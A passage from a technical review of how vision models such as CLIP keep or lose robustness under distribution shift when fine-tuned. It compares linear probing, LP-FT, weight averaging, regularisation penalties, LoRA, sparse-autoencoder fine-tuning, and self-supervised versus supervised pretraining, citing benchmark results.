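| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were no better at resisting two misleading cues at once. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in backbone size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars, but the UrbanCars differences varied greatly, and the larger model did better in almost as many comparisons as it did worse.

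Pretraining data made a bigger difference. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. The two averages cover different models, so they don't justify Sarridis and colleagues' attribution of the whole gap to filtering. In comparisons that held the model family, resolution and patch size constant, larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to give higher worst-group accuracy.

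## Feature extraction and fine-tuning tested on the same shifts

After choosing a backbone, an engineer still has to decide how much of it to train. According to the feature-distortion theorem, fine-tuning should do better on new data that resemble the training data, while a frozen backbone should do better under a large shift if its features are good. Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on ten shifts.

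### Three methods on ten shifts

They used a CLIP vision transformer for the four ImageNet shifts. For the other six, they used ResNet-50s pretrained with CLIP, MoCo-v2 or a version of MoCo for satellite images. They tried six learning rates for fine-tuning on the smaller datasets, with three runs per setting, and three learning rates on ImageNet, with one run each. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID images, and used the shifted images only for the final test.

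| Training data and shifted test data | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (a close imitation) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar classes, another source) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30, tested on other subtypes of the same 30 categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, tested on other subtypes of the same 17 animal groups | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
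| DomainNet sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, average of V2, R, Sketch and A | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| **Average OOD accuracy, ten shifts** | **59.3** | **66.2** | **68.9** |
| **Average ID accuracy, six datasets** | **85.1** | **82.9** | **85.7** |

Fine-tuning had the higher ID accuracy on five of the six datasets, and linear probing had the higher OOD accuracy on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2; on the latter, fine-tuning scored 71.5% and linear probing 69.7%. Both test sets closely resemble the training data, so the theory predicts that fine-tuning's better ID accuracy will carry over to them.

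Three shifts account for most of linear probing's advantage. It led by 24.2 points on DomainNet, 18.2 on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, but by only 2.5 to 5.9 points on the other five shifts where it did better. DomainNet is doubtful evidence that fine-tuning distorts features, because fine-tuning did worse there even on ID images (84.5%, against 89.4% for linear probing). The training set has only about 20,000 images, so fine-tuning may simply have overfitted. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD advantage shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

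LP-FT had the best average accuracy on both ID and OOD data. It clearly lost only on ID satellite images, where it scored 51.8% and fine-tuning scored 56.5%. On OOD data, its largest gains over linear probing were on CIFAR-10.1 (10.8 points) and STL (5.6 points). It gained a point or less on Living-17, DomainNet and the satellite images, and was slightly behind on Entity-30, though within the margin of error. So under a large shift, LP-FT is not much better than linear probing. Its main advantage is that an engineer can use it without knowing how large the shift will be.

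Kumar and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had gone on too long. They repeated the comparison, choosing the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the OOD test images, which an engineer could not do in practice. Fine-tuning's average rose to 61.3%, but linear probing still reached 67.1%. Both this result and the measured movement of the features described earlier agree with the theorem, whose bound on the OOD error holds at every step of fine-tuning.

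The theorem also requires good pretrained features. With the weaker backbone mentioned earlier, fine-tuning beat linear probing on both Living-17's ID images (96% to 92%) and its OOD images (71% to 66%). Kumar and colleagues expect preserving features to matter more as pretrained models improve.

### Robustness during training

Andreassen and colleagues found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) that effective robustness can fade late in fine-tuning. According to Kumar and colleagues, ID accuracy in that study kept rising while OOD accuracy levelled off.

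Those two observations are consistent because effective robustness is measured against a trend that rises with ID accuracy. Under the simplified trend used earlier, b = 1.2 × ID accuracy − 30, a model with 80% ID and 70% OOD accuracy is 4 points above the trend. If further training raises ID accuracy to 85% and leaves OOD accuracy at 70%, the model is 2 points below it. Effective robustness can therefore fall during fine-tuning without any loss of OOD accuracy, so a fall is not always a reason to stop early.

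The direction of the change can even depend on the measure. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These models copied a pretrained model's attention maps, which determine how the network combines parts of an image, but learned features from scratch. Across 15 runs, the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy rose with the number of epochs (a correlation of 0.978). When Ponnock recalculated the results as distance from a baseline trend, the relationship was negative.

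The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy can rise without any gain in effective robustness. On the simplified trend, a model with 70% ID accuracy has 54% OOD accuracy, a ratio of 0.77, and a model with 80% ID accuracy has 66% OOD accuracy, a ratio of 0.83. Studies of the same models can thus reach opposite conclusions about longer training, depending on whether they report the ratio or effective robustness.

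Longer training can also do harm. In *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026) extended the training of several existing methods for fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Both ID accuracy and the harmonic mean of ID and OOD accuracy fell.

### Averaging weights and reusing the pretraining loss

Several methods are designed to teach a model the task without losing what it could already do. The simplest is weight interpolation, which *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (Wortsman et al., 2021) introduced for CLIP under the name WiSE-FT.

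The engineer starts with a head built from the class names, so that the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned one have exactly the same layers. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, with a copy of the original weights set aside. At the end, the engineer averages each weight with its original value:

**θ = (1 − α) × θ(zero-shot) + α × θ(fine-tuned).**

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight started at 0.2 and fine-tuning moved it to 0.6, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than either original. Trying another α requires no further training, but choosing the best one requires data that represent the conditions in which the model will be used.

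It isn't obvious that averaging weights should work, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured the effect on CLIP's features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale. After plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, the features had a similarity of 0.40 to those of the zero-shot model. WiSE-FT, which averages the two models' weights, restored more of the original geometry (0.83) than averaging their features did (0.67).

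FLYP, short for "fine-tune like you pretrain", changes the training loss instead. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP trains the image network and a head with cross-entropy and no longer uses the text network. FLYP, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps both networks and the loss from CLIP's pretraining. It turns each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", so a batch of B labelled images becomes B image-text pairs. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write the loss as

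**−(1/2B) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ/τ) ) ],**

where sᵢₖ is the cosine between the features of image i and those of text k, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. The first logarithm rises as image i becomes more similar to its own text than to the other texts. The second rises as text i becomes more similar to its own image than to the other images. Training updates both networks, and the finished model classifies as zero-shot CLIP does.

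One difficulty is that class labels repeat, whereas captions on the web are nearly all different. In a batch of 512 ImageNet pictures, a picture has about a 40% chance of sharing its class with at least one other. The loss treats that other picture's text as a mismatch even though the wording is identical. Repeats are much more common in camera-trap data, because about a third of the pictures are empty. Oh and colleagues count all pairs from the same class as matches. In their set-up, which also adds an altered copy of every image, this raised a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 78.4% and its average accuracy on five shifted sets from 46.4% to 51.0%.

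### Penalties for moving away from the pretrained model

A third approach adds a penalty R to the task loss, so that training minimises

**task loss + λ × R,**

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, sort the existing methods by what they hold in place. L2-SP penalizes the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖². LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the features that the current and pretrained models give the same image. Other methods penalize changes in the model's outputs.

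These penalties have different effects even in a linear model. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, solved one in which a linear image network learns to match the output of a frozen text network. Consider a single direction in the space of inputs. Let w₀ be the pretrained weight in that direction, w* the weight that best fits the task, and s the sum of the squares of the training inputs' components along it. Their solutions then reduce to

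| Method | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | w* if s > 0, and w₀ if s = 0 |
| Penalty on weights | (s w* + λ w₀) / (s + λ) |
| Penalty on features | (w* + λ w₀) / (1 + λ) if s > 0, and w₀ if s = 0 |

Suppose the pretrained weight w₀ is 1, the best-fit weight w* is 3 and λ = 1. In a direction where the training images vary a lot (s = 9), the penalty on weights gives 2.8, close to the best fit. In a direction where they vary little (s = 0.25), it gives 1.4, close to the pretrained value. The penalty on features gives 2 in both cases. Penalizing the weights thus lets the model adapt where the task data provide the most evidence, while penalizing the features keeps the same share of the old weight in every direction the data cover.

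A fixed anchor keeps the model from fully reaching the best fit for the task. Some methods therefore penalize the distance from a moving target, usually a running average of the model's recent weights. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues point out that this average catches up with the model as training settles, so the penalty fades. They propose an average in which weights from the start of training continue to count, and report higher OOD accuracy with three CLIP backbones.

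A model's features can also change without changing how they relate to one another, because the distances between points stay the same if every point moves by the same amount in the same direction. Suzuki and colleagues therefore let fine-tuning shift the features, but penalize it for shifting some images and texts differently from others. They measured the shifts on a reference collection of three million captioned web images. Across all pairs of features, the correlation between distances before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet was 0.981 for their method and 0.825 for FLYP, so using the pretraining loss again does not by itself preserve the pretrained geometry.

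Most of these penalties apply only to the task's own images, so they may miss changes in how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues found that existing penalties helped with some CLIP architectures but not others. Their method applies randomly chosen distortions to the training images and penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the distorted images. This covers more kinds of input, but random distortions are a rough substitute for an unknown shift.

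### Low-rank updates and sparse autoencoders

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the update instead of penalizing its size. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices,

**W = W₀ + BA,**

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, while an update with r = 4 has 6,144, or about 1% as many. One of the two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as its pretrained self. The update can still be large, but it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions.

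Restricting updates to low rank need not reduce accuracy on the task. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on five of six image models, and the choice of rank r between 1 and 16 made little difference. One model scored 76.70% with r = 1 and 77.02% with r = 16. Low-rank updates are also small enough to produce separately for each place a model is used. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) builds one for each new camera trap from a few of its pictures, and reached a macro F1 of 39.2 at iWildCam's new cameras, against 35.2 for full fine-tuning. The comparison favours the low-rank method because full fine-tuning used no pictures from the new cameras.

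Sparse-autoencoder fine-tuning, or SAE-FT, tries to control which visual concepts the model uses. Morelli and colleagues begin with the features r that the untouched CLIP model gives each image. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites r as a much longer list of numbers s, all but a few of them zero, and then reconstructs r from that list:

**s = TopK(Wₑ r), reconstructed r = W_d s.**

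TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each position in the list tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint". The researchers then freeze the autoencoder and fine-tune CLIP's image network with two penalties added to the task loss.

The first penalty is ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖², where Δr and Δs are the changes in an image's features and in its list of concepts since the start of fine-tuning. It is small when the autoencoder's concepts can account for the change in the features. The second penalizes any concept that is now active for an image but was not in the original model. Together they let fine-tuning change the strength of concepts already active for an image, but discourage it from adding new ones. The autoencoder is needed only during training.

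In one example, zero-shot CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Both concepts were active, but "schooner" was stronger. After SAE-FT, both were still active, but "pirate ship" was stronger. Across ImageNet's test images, 78% of the original model's active concepts remained after SAE-FT, compared with 67% after fine-tuning with a plain penalty on the features, 43% after WiSE-FT and 19% after ordinary fine-tuning.

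### How the remedies compare

Morelli and colleagues compare these methods on ImageNet and iWildCam, using the ViT-B/16 version of OpenAI's CLIP. The OOD figure for ImageNet is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and the iWildCam figures are macro F1 scores.

| Method | ImageNet, ID (%) | ImageNet, OOD (%) | Known cameras (F1) | New cameras (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
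| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| Penalty on features | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |

All the methods share a backbone and test sets, but the researchers took the results for plain fine-tuning and FLYP from an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, and WiSE-FT's ImageNet results from Wortsman and colleagues. Small differences between rows could therefore come from training details.

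On ImageNet, plain fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 13 points and left average OOD accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 6.4 on ImageNet-R and 5.5 on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT, the penalty on features and SAE-FT all beat plain fine-tuning by more than 5 points under shift without losing ID accuracy. The three are within 0.2 points of one another, so the sparse autoencoder adds almost no robustness here over a simple penalty. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over direct penalties marginal and put more weight on being able to see which concepts change.

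The methods rank differently on the camera traps, so a method's results on ImageNet are poor evidence of how it will do on wildlife. Zero-shot CLIP has a macro F1 of only 11.0 at new cameras, so it has little relevant skill to preserve, and staying close to it can hurt. WiSE-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning even with the best α, 0.8, and its macro F1 fell to 30.8 with α = 0.5. The penalty on features also did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. SAE-FT did 2.5 points better, but its results had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. CaRot, which combines FLYP's loss with a moving-average target, beat plain fine-tuning by 4.6 points on ImageNet's shifts but did 6.4 points worse at new cameras.

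LP-FT is missing from that comparison, but Suzuki and colleagues include it in theirs. On ImageNet, it averaged 60.3% over five shifted sets, against 54.9% for plain fine-tuning and 58.7% for zero-shot CLIP. On images from iWildCam's new cameras, LP-FT and plain fine-tuning performed about the same, with macro F1 scores of 34.7 and 35.0. Suzuki and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-trained models on ten unrelated tasks, such as recognising flowers and aircraft, by comparing images with the class names. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 66.0% on these tasks. LP-FT reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, averaging 51.0%, against 35.7% for plain fine-tuning and 63.7% for their own method.

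Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely between papers. On the same four ImageNet shifts, a CLIP model of this size averages 48% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, 55% in Suzuki and colleagues' experiments, and 59% in the table above. The starting head probably explains part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues started from a random head, as the theorem assumes, whereas Wortsman and colleagues started from the class names, which already give a good head. An engineer who would start from the class names anyway may therefore see a smaller advantage from LP-FT than in the first experiments.

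### When fine-tuning destroys robustness

The strongest evidence against relying on these remedies comes from ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark by Hwang and colleagues. Most studies fine-tune on the full ImageNet training set, but ImageNet-RIB fine-tunes on a much smaller specialised set and measures how accuracy changes on other kinds of image.

The benchmark has eight datasets. Five are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three consist of ImageNet photographs that a computer has turned into cartoons, turned into drawings, or corrupted with effects such as blur and noise. The researchers fine-tune a model on each dataset in turn and average the change in its robustness over the other seven.

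The table shows the mean over all eight rounds, in percentage points, for four versions of the ViT-B/16 transformer, each named after its first pretraining dataset. All four had also trained on ordinary ImageNet before the experiment began.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI's 400 million | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
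| Penalty on outputs (LwF) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Weighted penalty on weights (EWC) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

LwF penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the new training images. EWC penalizes changes in the weights, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more to the earlier task.

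The two models with the most pretraining data had large losses in accuracy. The LAION-2B model started with an average accuracy of about 60% on the eight datasets, compared with about 42% for the ImageNet-1K model. After plain fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 22% on datasets it had not been fine-tuned on, while the ImageNet-1K model averaged about 43%.

LP-FT recovered only one of the 38 points. One reason is that every model already had an accurate head for ImageNet's classes, so the first stage of LP-FT, which is meant to provide such a head, had little to add. Because the models started with accurate heads, a random head can't have caused the collapse. The feature-distortion theorem gives only a lower bound on the error, and a good starting head makes that bound small but doesn't guarantee a small error.

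The small fine-tuning sets probably also contributed to the collapse. Some have 10,000 images or fewer, and ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Training on 200 classes gives the model no examples of the other 800 and repeatedly lowers the scores it assigns them. But the ImageNet-1K model trained on the same sets and improved slightly on average, so small size and missing classes cannot by themselves explain the collapse. Something about the other two backbones must have made them more vulnerable.

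That vulnerability may have to do with the learning rate. Hwang and colleagues trained every backbone for ten epochs at a starting rate of 0.001, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose among several rates for each dataset. If the CLIP models need smaller steps, a shared rate would damage them most. The results are consistent with this. Losses were small when the backbone was frozen or could change only through low-rank updates, larger under EWC, and largest when all the weights could change freely. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models also lost almost the same amount, though the LAION-2B model had five times as much pretraining data.

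Some evidence goes against this explanation too. Hwang and colleagues saw the same problem in a model pretrained on 400 million LAION images, but not in one pretrained on 100 million. The amount of pretraining data therefore seems to matter in itself, unless more pretraining also makes a model more sensitive to the learning rate. Repeating the benchmark with a learning rate chosen separately for each backbone would help settle the question.

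Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model is not necessarily the best starting point for a specialised task. Their results support this for full fine-tuning on a small dataset with fixed settings. With linear probing, however, the LAION-2B model kept an average of about 58% on the other datasets, while the ImageNet-1K model reached only about 46% with the best method in the study. The stronger backbone was therefore the better choice for robustness when frozen, although a frozen backbone usually learns the new task less well.

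Freezing the backbone sometimes reduces accuracy more than fine-tuning does. For a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, linear probing lowered average accuracy by 11.2 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 5.2. Freezing preserves the features, but retraining the head on a few classes can still make it less accurate on the others.

### Better features from inside the backbone

Linear probing normally uses the output of the backbone's last layer. The last layers adapt most closely to the pretraining objective, so earlier ones may keep more of the information that a new task needs. An engineer can use features from these earlier layers without changing any pretrained weights.

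Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, searched for the best place in a vision transformer to train a linear classifier. A vision transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which performs several operations in turn. The researchers trained a classifier on the output of eight operations at different depths, for 15 pretrained models and 18 image datasets, which took nearly 90,000 tests.

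Researchers usually take features from the output of a whole block, but that operation was part of the best combination of operation and depth in only 5.9% of the 270 model-dataset pairs. The activation inside the block's feedforward network was part of the best combination most often, in 64.8% of pairs. At that point the block has expanded its features into a longer list, which it then compresses, so some of the gain may come from giving the linear classifier more features.

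Taking these activations from the last block, without any search, improved accuracy in 63.7% of cases. The improvement was more consistent on difficult data. On datasets from WILDS and DomainNet, the four models with about 300 million weights improved in 89.3% of cases, by an average of 1.8 points. On iWildCam, the change ranged from −0.3 to +5.8 points. However, these results mostly concern the distance between the pretraining data and the task data, not a shift between training and use.

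To test such a shift directly, Odonnat and colleagues trained the linear classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and evaluated them on images with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best place in the network to attach a classifier tended to be earlier, and its accuracy advantage over the usual place grew. One plausible explanation is that corruption disturbs the features slightly more at each successive layer.

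That best place is hard to find in practice because the researchers identified it from accuracy on the test images. On the three corrupted datasets in their main comparison, the best place gained 1.55 points on average across the four models, but the fixed rule gained only 0.2. An engineer without examples of the shifted data can use the fixed rule but cannot count on the larger gain.

The benefit also shrinks as pretraining grows. Choosing the best place in the network to take features from removed 15.7% of the errors for the supervised vision transformers, which had the least pretraining, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had the most. Fine-tuning largely removes the reason to use features from earlier layers. Before fine-tuning, middle layers gave the best features when the new data differed greatly from the pretraining data, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

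## Self-supervised and supervised pretraining compared

Some of the backbones in the last section learned from human labels, some from captions and some from images alone. Comparing the released models can't show which kind of pretraining produces the most robust models, because the self-supervised ones have often trained on far more images. Answering that question requires experiments that change only the training objective and keep the data and network the same.

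### How the self-supervised objectives work

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR compare randomly altered copies of images, two for each image in a batch. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, gives the usual loss. For copy i, whose partner is copy j, it is

**−log [ exp(sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(rᵢ, rₖ)/τ) ],**

where r stands for a copy's features, sim is their cosine similarity, and k runs over all the other copies in the batch. Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and of 0.5 and 0.2 to two copies of other images. With τ = 0.5 the fraction is 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. Without the other images, the backbone could minimise the loss by giving every picture the same features, a failure known as collapse.

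DINO avoids collapse without contrasting different images. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The program takes two large crops and several small ones from each image. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them. Each network turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of outputs that have no preset meaning, and training minimises

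**−Σ P_teacher(u) · log P_student(v),**

summed over every large crop u and every other crop v of the same image. If a small crop shows only an animal's tail, the student has to predict from the tail what the teacher outputs for most of the animal. The teacher has no training of its own, because its weights are a running average of the student's. To prevent collapse, the program subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops one output from winning for every image, and then sharpens the probabilities, which stops them from all becoming equal.

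DINOv2 also hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's outputs for those patches. DINOv3 applies this approach on a larger scale and is designed to keep more local detail in the features.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides some of an image's patches, passes the visible ones through the backbone, and trains a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values, so MAE needs no teacher. A related method, I-JEPA, predicts the hidden regions' features instead of their pixels.

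CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it matches images with human-written captions, so it is not self-supervised in the sense used here.

Different self-supervised objectives produce quite different features. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, trained the same transformer on frames from the same videos for 80,000 updates per objective, then froze it and trained small heads. On ImageNet, DINOv2's objective reached 62.2%, I-JEPA's 48.3% and MAE's 42.7%. But MAE was far better at estimating how a camera had rotated between frames, with 86.2% accuracy against DINOv2's 45.2%. MAE is known to keep improving with much longer training, so the short schedule may have disadvantaged it. None of these tests involved a distribution shift, but the results are a reason not to generalise from one self-supervised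 method to all of them.

### Why self-supervision might help under a shift

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that a supervised network gains little from learning a second cue if one easy cue is enough to predict the labels. A self-supervised objective depends on the whole image, so its features may retain both cues.

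Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, offer a different reason, based on the random alterations. In their example, the labelled images are sketches of clocks and butterflies, and the classifier has to work on photographs. Pretraining uses unlabelled sketches and photographs of both. Removing colour makes a photograph look more like a sketch, and a very small crop of a clock can resemble a very small crop of a butterfly. The alterations therefore link the four kinds of image. The strength of a link is the probability that two images of the given kinds arise as altered copies of one original. This probability is ρ for images of the same class and style, α for the same class in different styles, β for different classes in the same style, and γ when both differ.

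One version of the contrastive loss can be analyzed exactly, and the best features for it are the strongest patterns in these links. The table gives the strengths of the four patterns for two invented sets of links. In case 1, ρ = 10, α = 6, β = 5 and γ = 3. Case 2 is the same except that α = 3 and γ = 4.

| Pattern | Strength | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds alike | ρ + α + β + γ | 24 | 22 |
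| Sketches against photographs | ρ + β − α − γ | 6 | 8 |
| Clocks against butterflies | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 | 4 |
| Clock sketches and butterfly photographs against the rest | ρ + γ − α − β | 2 | 6 |

A backbone with three features keeps the three strongest patterns. In case 1 it drops the last pattern, so class and style have separate features. A linear head trained on sketches uses the class feature, so it also classifies the photographs correctly. In case 2 the backbone drops the class pattern. The only remaining feature that distinguishes a clock sketch from a butterfly sketch has the opposite sign for photographs, so the head misclassifies every photograph.

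Transfer therefore works if the alterations are most likely to change neither class nor style, and least likely to change both (ρ > max(α, β) and min(α, β) > γ). Shen and colleagues prove that, for a random network of links with many classes, the error on the unlabelled style goes to zero under this condition as the number of images grows. Transfer can work even when the features reveal the style. In case 1 they separate sketches from photographs perfectly, whereas many earlier methods tried to make the two indistinguishable.

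Shen and colleagues estimated the links in real data by training classifiers to tell two kinds of altered images apart. They took a high error rate as a sign of a strong link. On DomainNet, the error was 27.4% for the same class in different styles, 32.9% for different classes in the same style, and 25.1% when both differed. The condition held by a small margin. A formula based on the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in accuracy across 12 pairs of styles, but its two parameters were fitted to only those 12 points.

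An intervention on Living-17 provides better evidence. The researchers removed the images most likely to link the labelled and unlabelled domains by pretraining only on images that a classifier could confidently assign to one or the other. This lowered accuracy on the unlabelled domain by 4 to 16 points compared with pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

Self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning on one style reached 44.9% on the other styles of DomainNet, compared with 37.7% for supervised training from scratch with the same alterations. On Living-17 the figures were 75.1% and 63.3%. The pretraining data included unlabelled images from the target domain, as the theory assumes. The results therefore explain how pretraining can use unlabelled examples of a shift, but they don't imply that self-supervision prepares a model for a style missing from its pretraining data.

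### The same images with and without labels

To isolate the effect of labels, Shi and colleagues trained backbones from scratch on each task's own images, using the same network and alterations. They compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. They froze each backbone and trained two linear heads, one on the original training distribution and one on a separate labelled sample of the shifted data.

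Two of the tests had an extreme shortcut. In MNIST-CIFAR, each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with 0 always beside a car and 1 always beside an aeroplane. In the shifted images the pairing was random, and the classifier had to recognise the photograph. In CdSprites, colour predicted shape perfectly in training and not at all in the shifted images. The table gives accuracy on shifted images, averaged over the self-supervised methods.

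| Test | Self-supervised, ordinary head (%) | Supervised, ordinary head (%) | Self-supervised, refitted head (%) | Supervised, refitted head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, object in the photograph | 51.3 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 51.5 |
| CdSprites, shape | 33.4 | 33.3 | 82.7 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 81.0 | 79.4 | 89.8 | 86.8 |
| FMoW, later years (worst region) | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 35.6 |

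With a refitted head, the self-supervised backbones did far better on the two artificial tests, because their features had kept usable information about the photograph and the supervised features contained almost none. With an ordinary head, both did no better than guessing among two objects or three shapes. The self-supervised models therefore still relied on the shortcut, but in the head rather than the backbone.

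Self-supervision alone therefore does not correct for biased task data. It can make a correction more effective if someone collects labelled examples that lack the shortcut, as in the last-layer reweighting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined with CLIP.

The results on natural shifts were mixed. With refitted heads, self-supervised backbones led by 3 points on the tumour slides, where results vary by a point or two between runs, and supervised backbones led by 6 points on the satellite images. When Shi and colleagues selected the satellite training images so that region partly predicted the class, the supervised lead shrank to 2.3 points. When region completely predicted the class, self-supervised backbones led by 1.2 points. *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (2023) also reports that self-supervised features' performance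 clearly depends on the severity of the shift.

Shi and colleagues put more weight on how far each model's accuracy falls under the shift. On the satellite images, the drop from ID accuracy to OOD accuracy with a refitted head was 37.7 points for supervised training and 9.1 for self-supervision. Those drops imply ID scores of 73.3% and 38.7%, so the self-supervised models lost less mainly because they started much lower. The supervised model was still more accurate on the shifted images. Unlike effective robustness, this measure does not correct for the different starting points.

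### Wildlife features from ImageNet and iNaturalist

The comparison is closer to ordinary practice when the backbone is pretrained on a large general dataset. Van Horn, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, built 164 yes-or-no tasks on nature photographs, such as whether a plant is diseased or a bird is in its first year. For each task they trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen ResNet-50.

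A backbone pretrained on ImageNet with labels averaged 74.4%. The best self-supervised backbone averaged 73.3%. It was trained on the same images with SwAV, which matches crops through clusters of similar images. Supervised training on iNat2021, a set of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, raised the average to 80.6%, while SimCLR on the same photographs reached only 68.9%. The supervised iNat2021 network had an advantage because its training started from ImageNet weights.

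Self-supervised backbones also recognised birds less well after pretraining on iNat2021 than on ImageNet, even though iNat2021 has 1,486 bird species and ImageNet about 60. Van Horn and colleagues suggest that researchers had designed the random crops for ImageNet, where the main object usually fills much of the frame. If a bird occupies a small corner, two crops may share only foliage. Under the linking theory, such crops connect pictures by background instead of by species. Camera-trap images probably have the same problem, because the animals in them are often small or far from the centre.

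These results are for methods from 2020, and self-supervised training has improved a great deal since then. They also concern new tasks, not a shift between training and use.

Self-supervised and supervised models differ even less after fine-tuning on a large wildlife dataset. Tendle and Hasan (2021), in *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations*, fine-tuned ImageNet backbones on 757,000 camera-trap images from the Serengeti.

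| Starting weights for a ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Epochs to best result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.2 | 31 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 91.9 | 18 |
| SimCLR | 90.6 | 20 |
| SwAV | 92.1 | 6 |
| Barlow Twins | 92.8 | 11 |
| DeepCluster | 93.0 | 10 |

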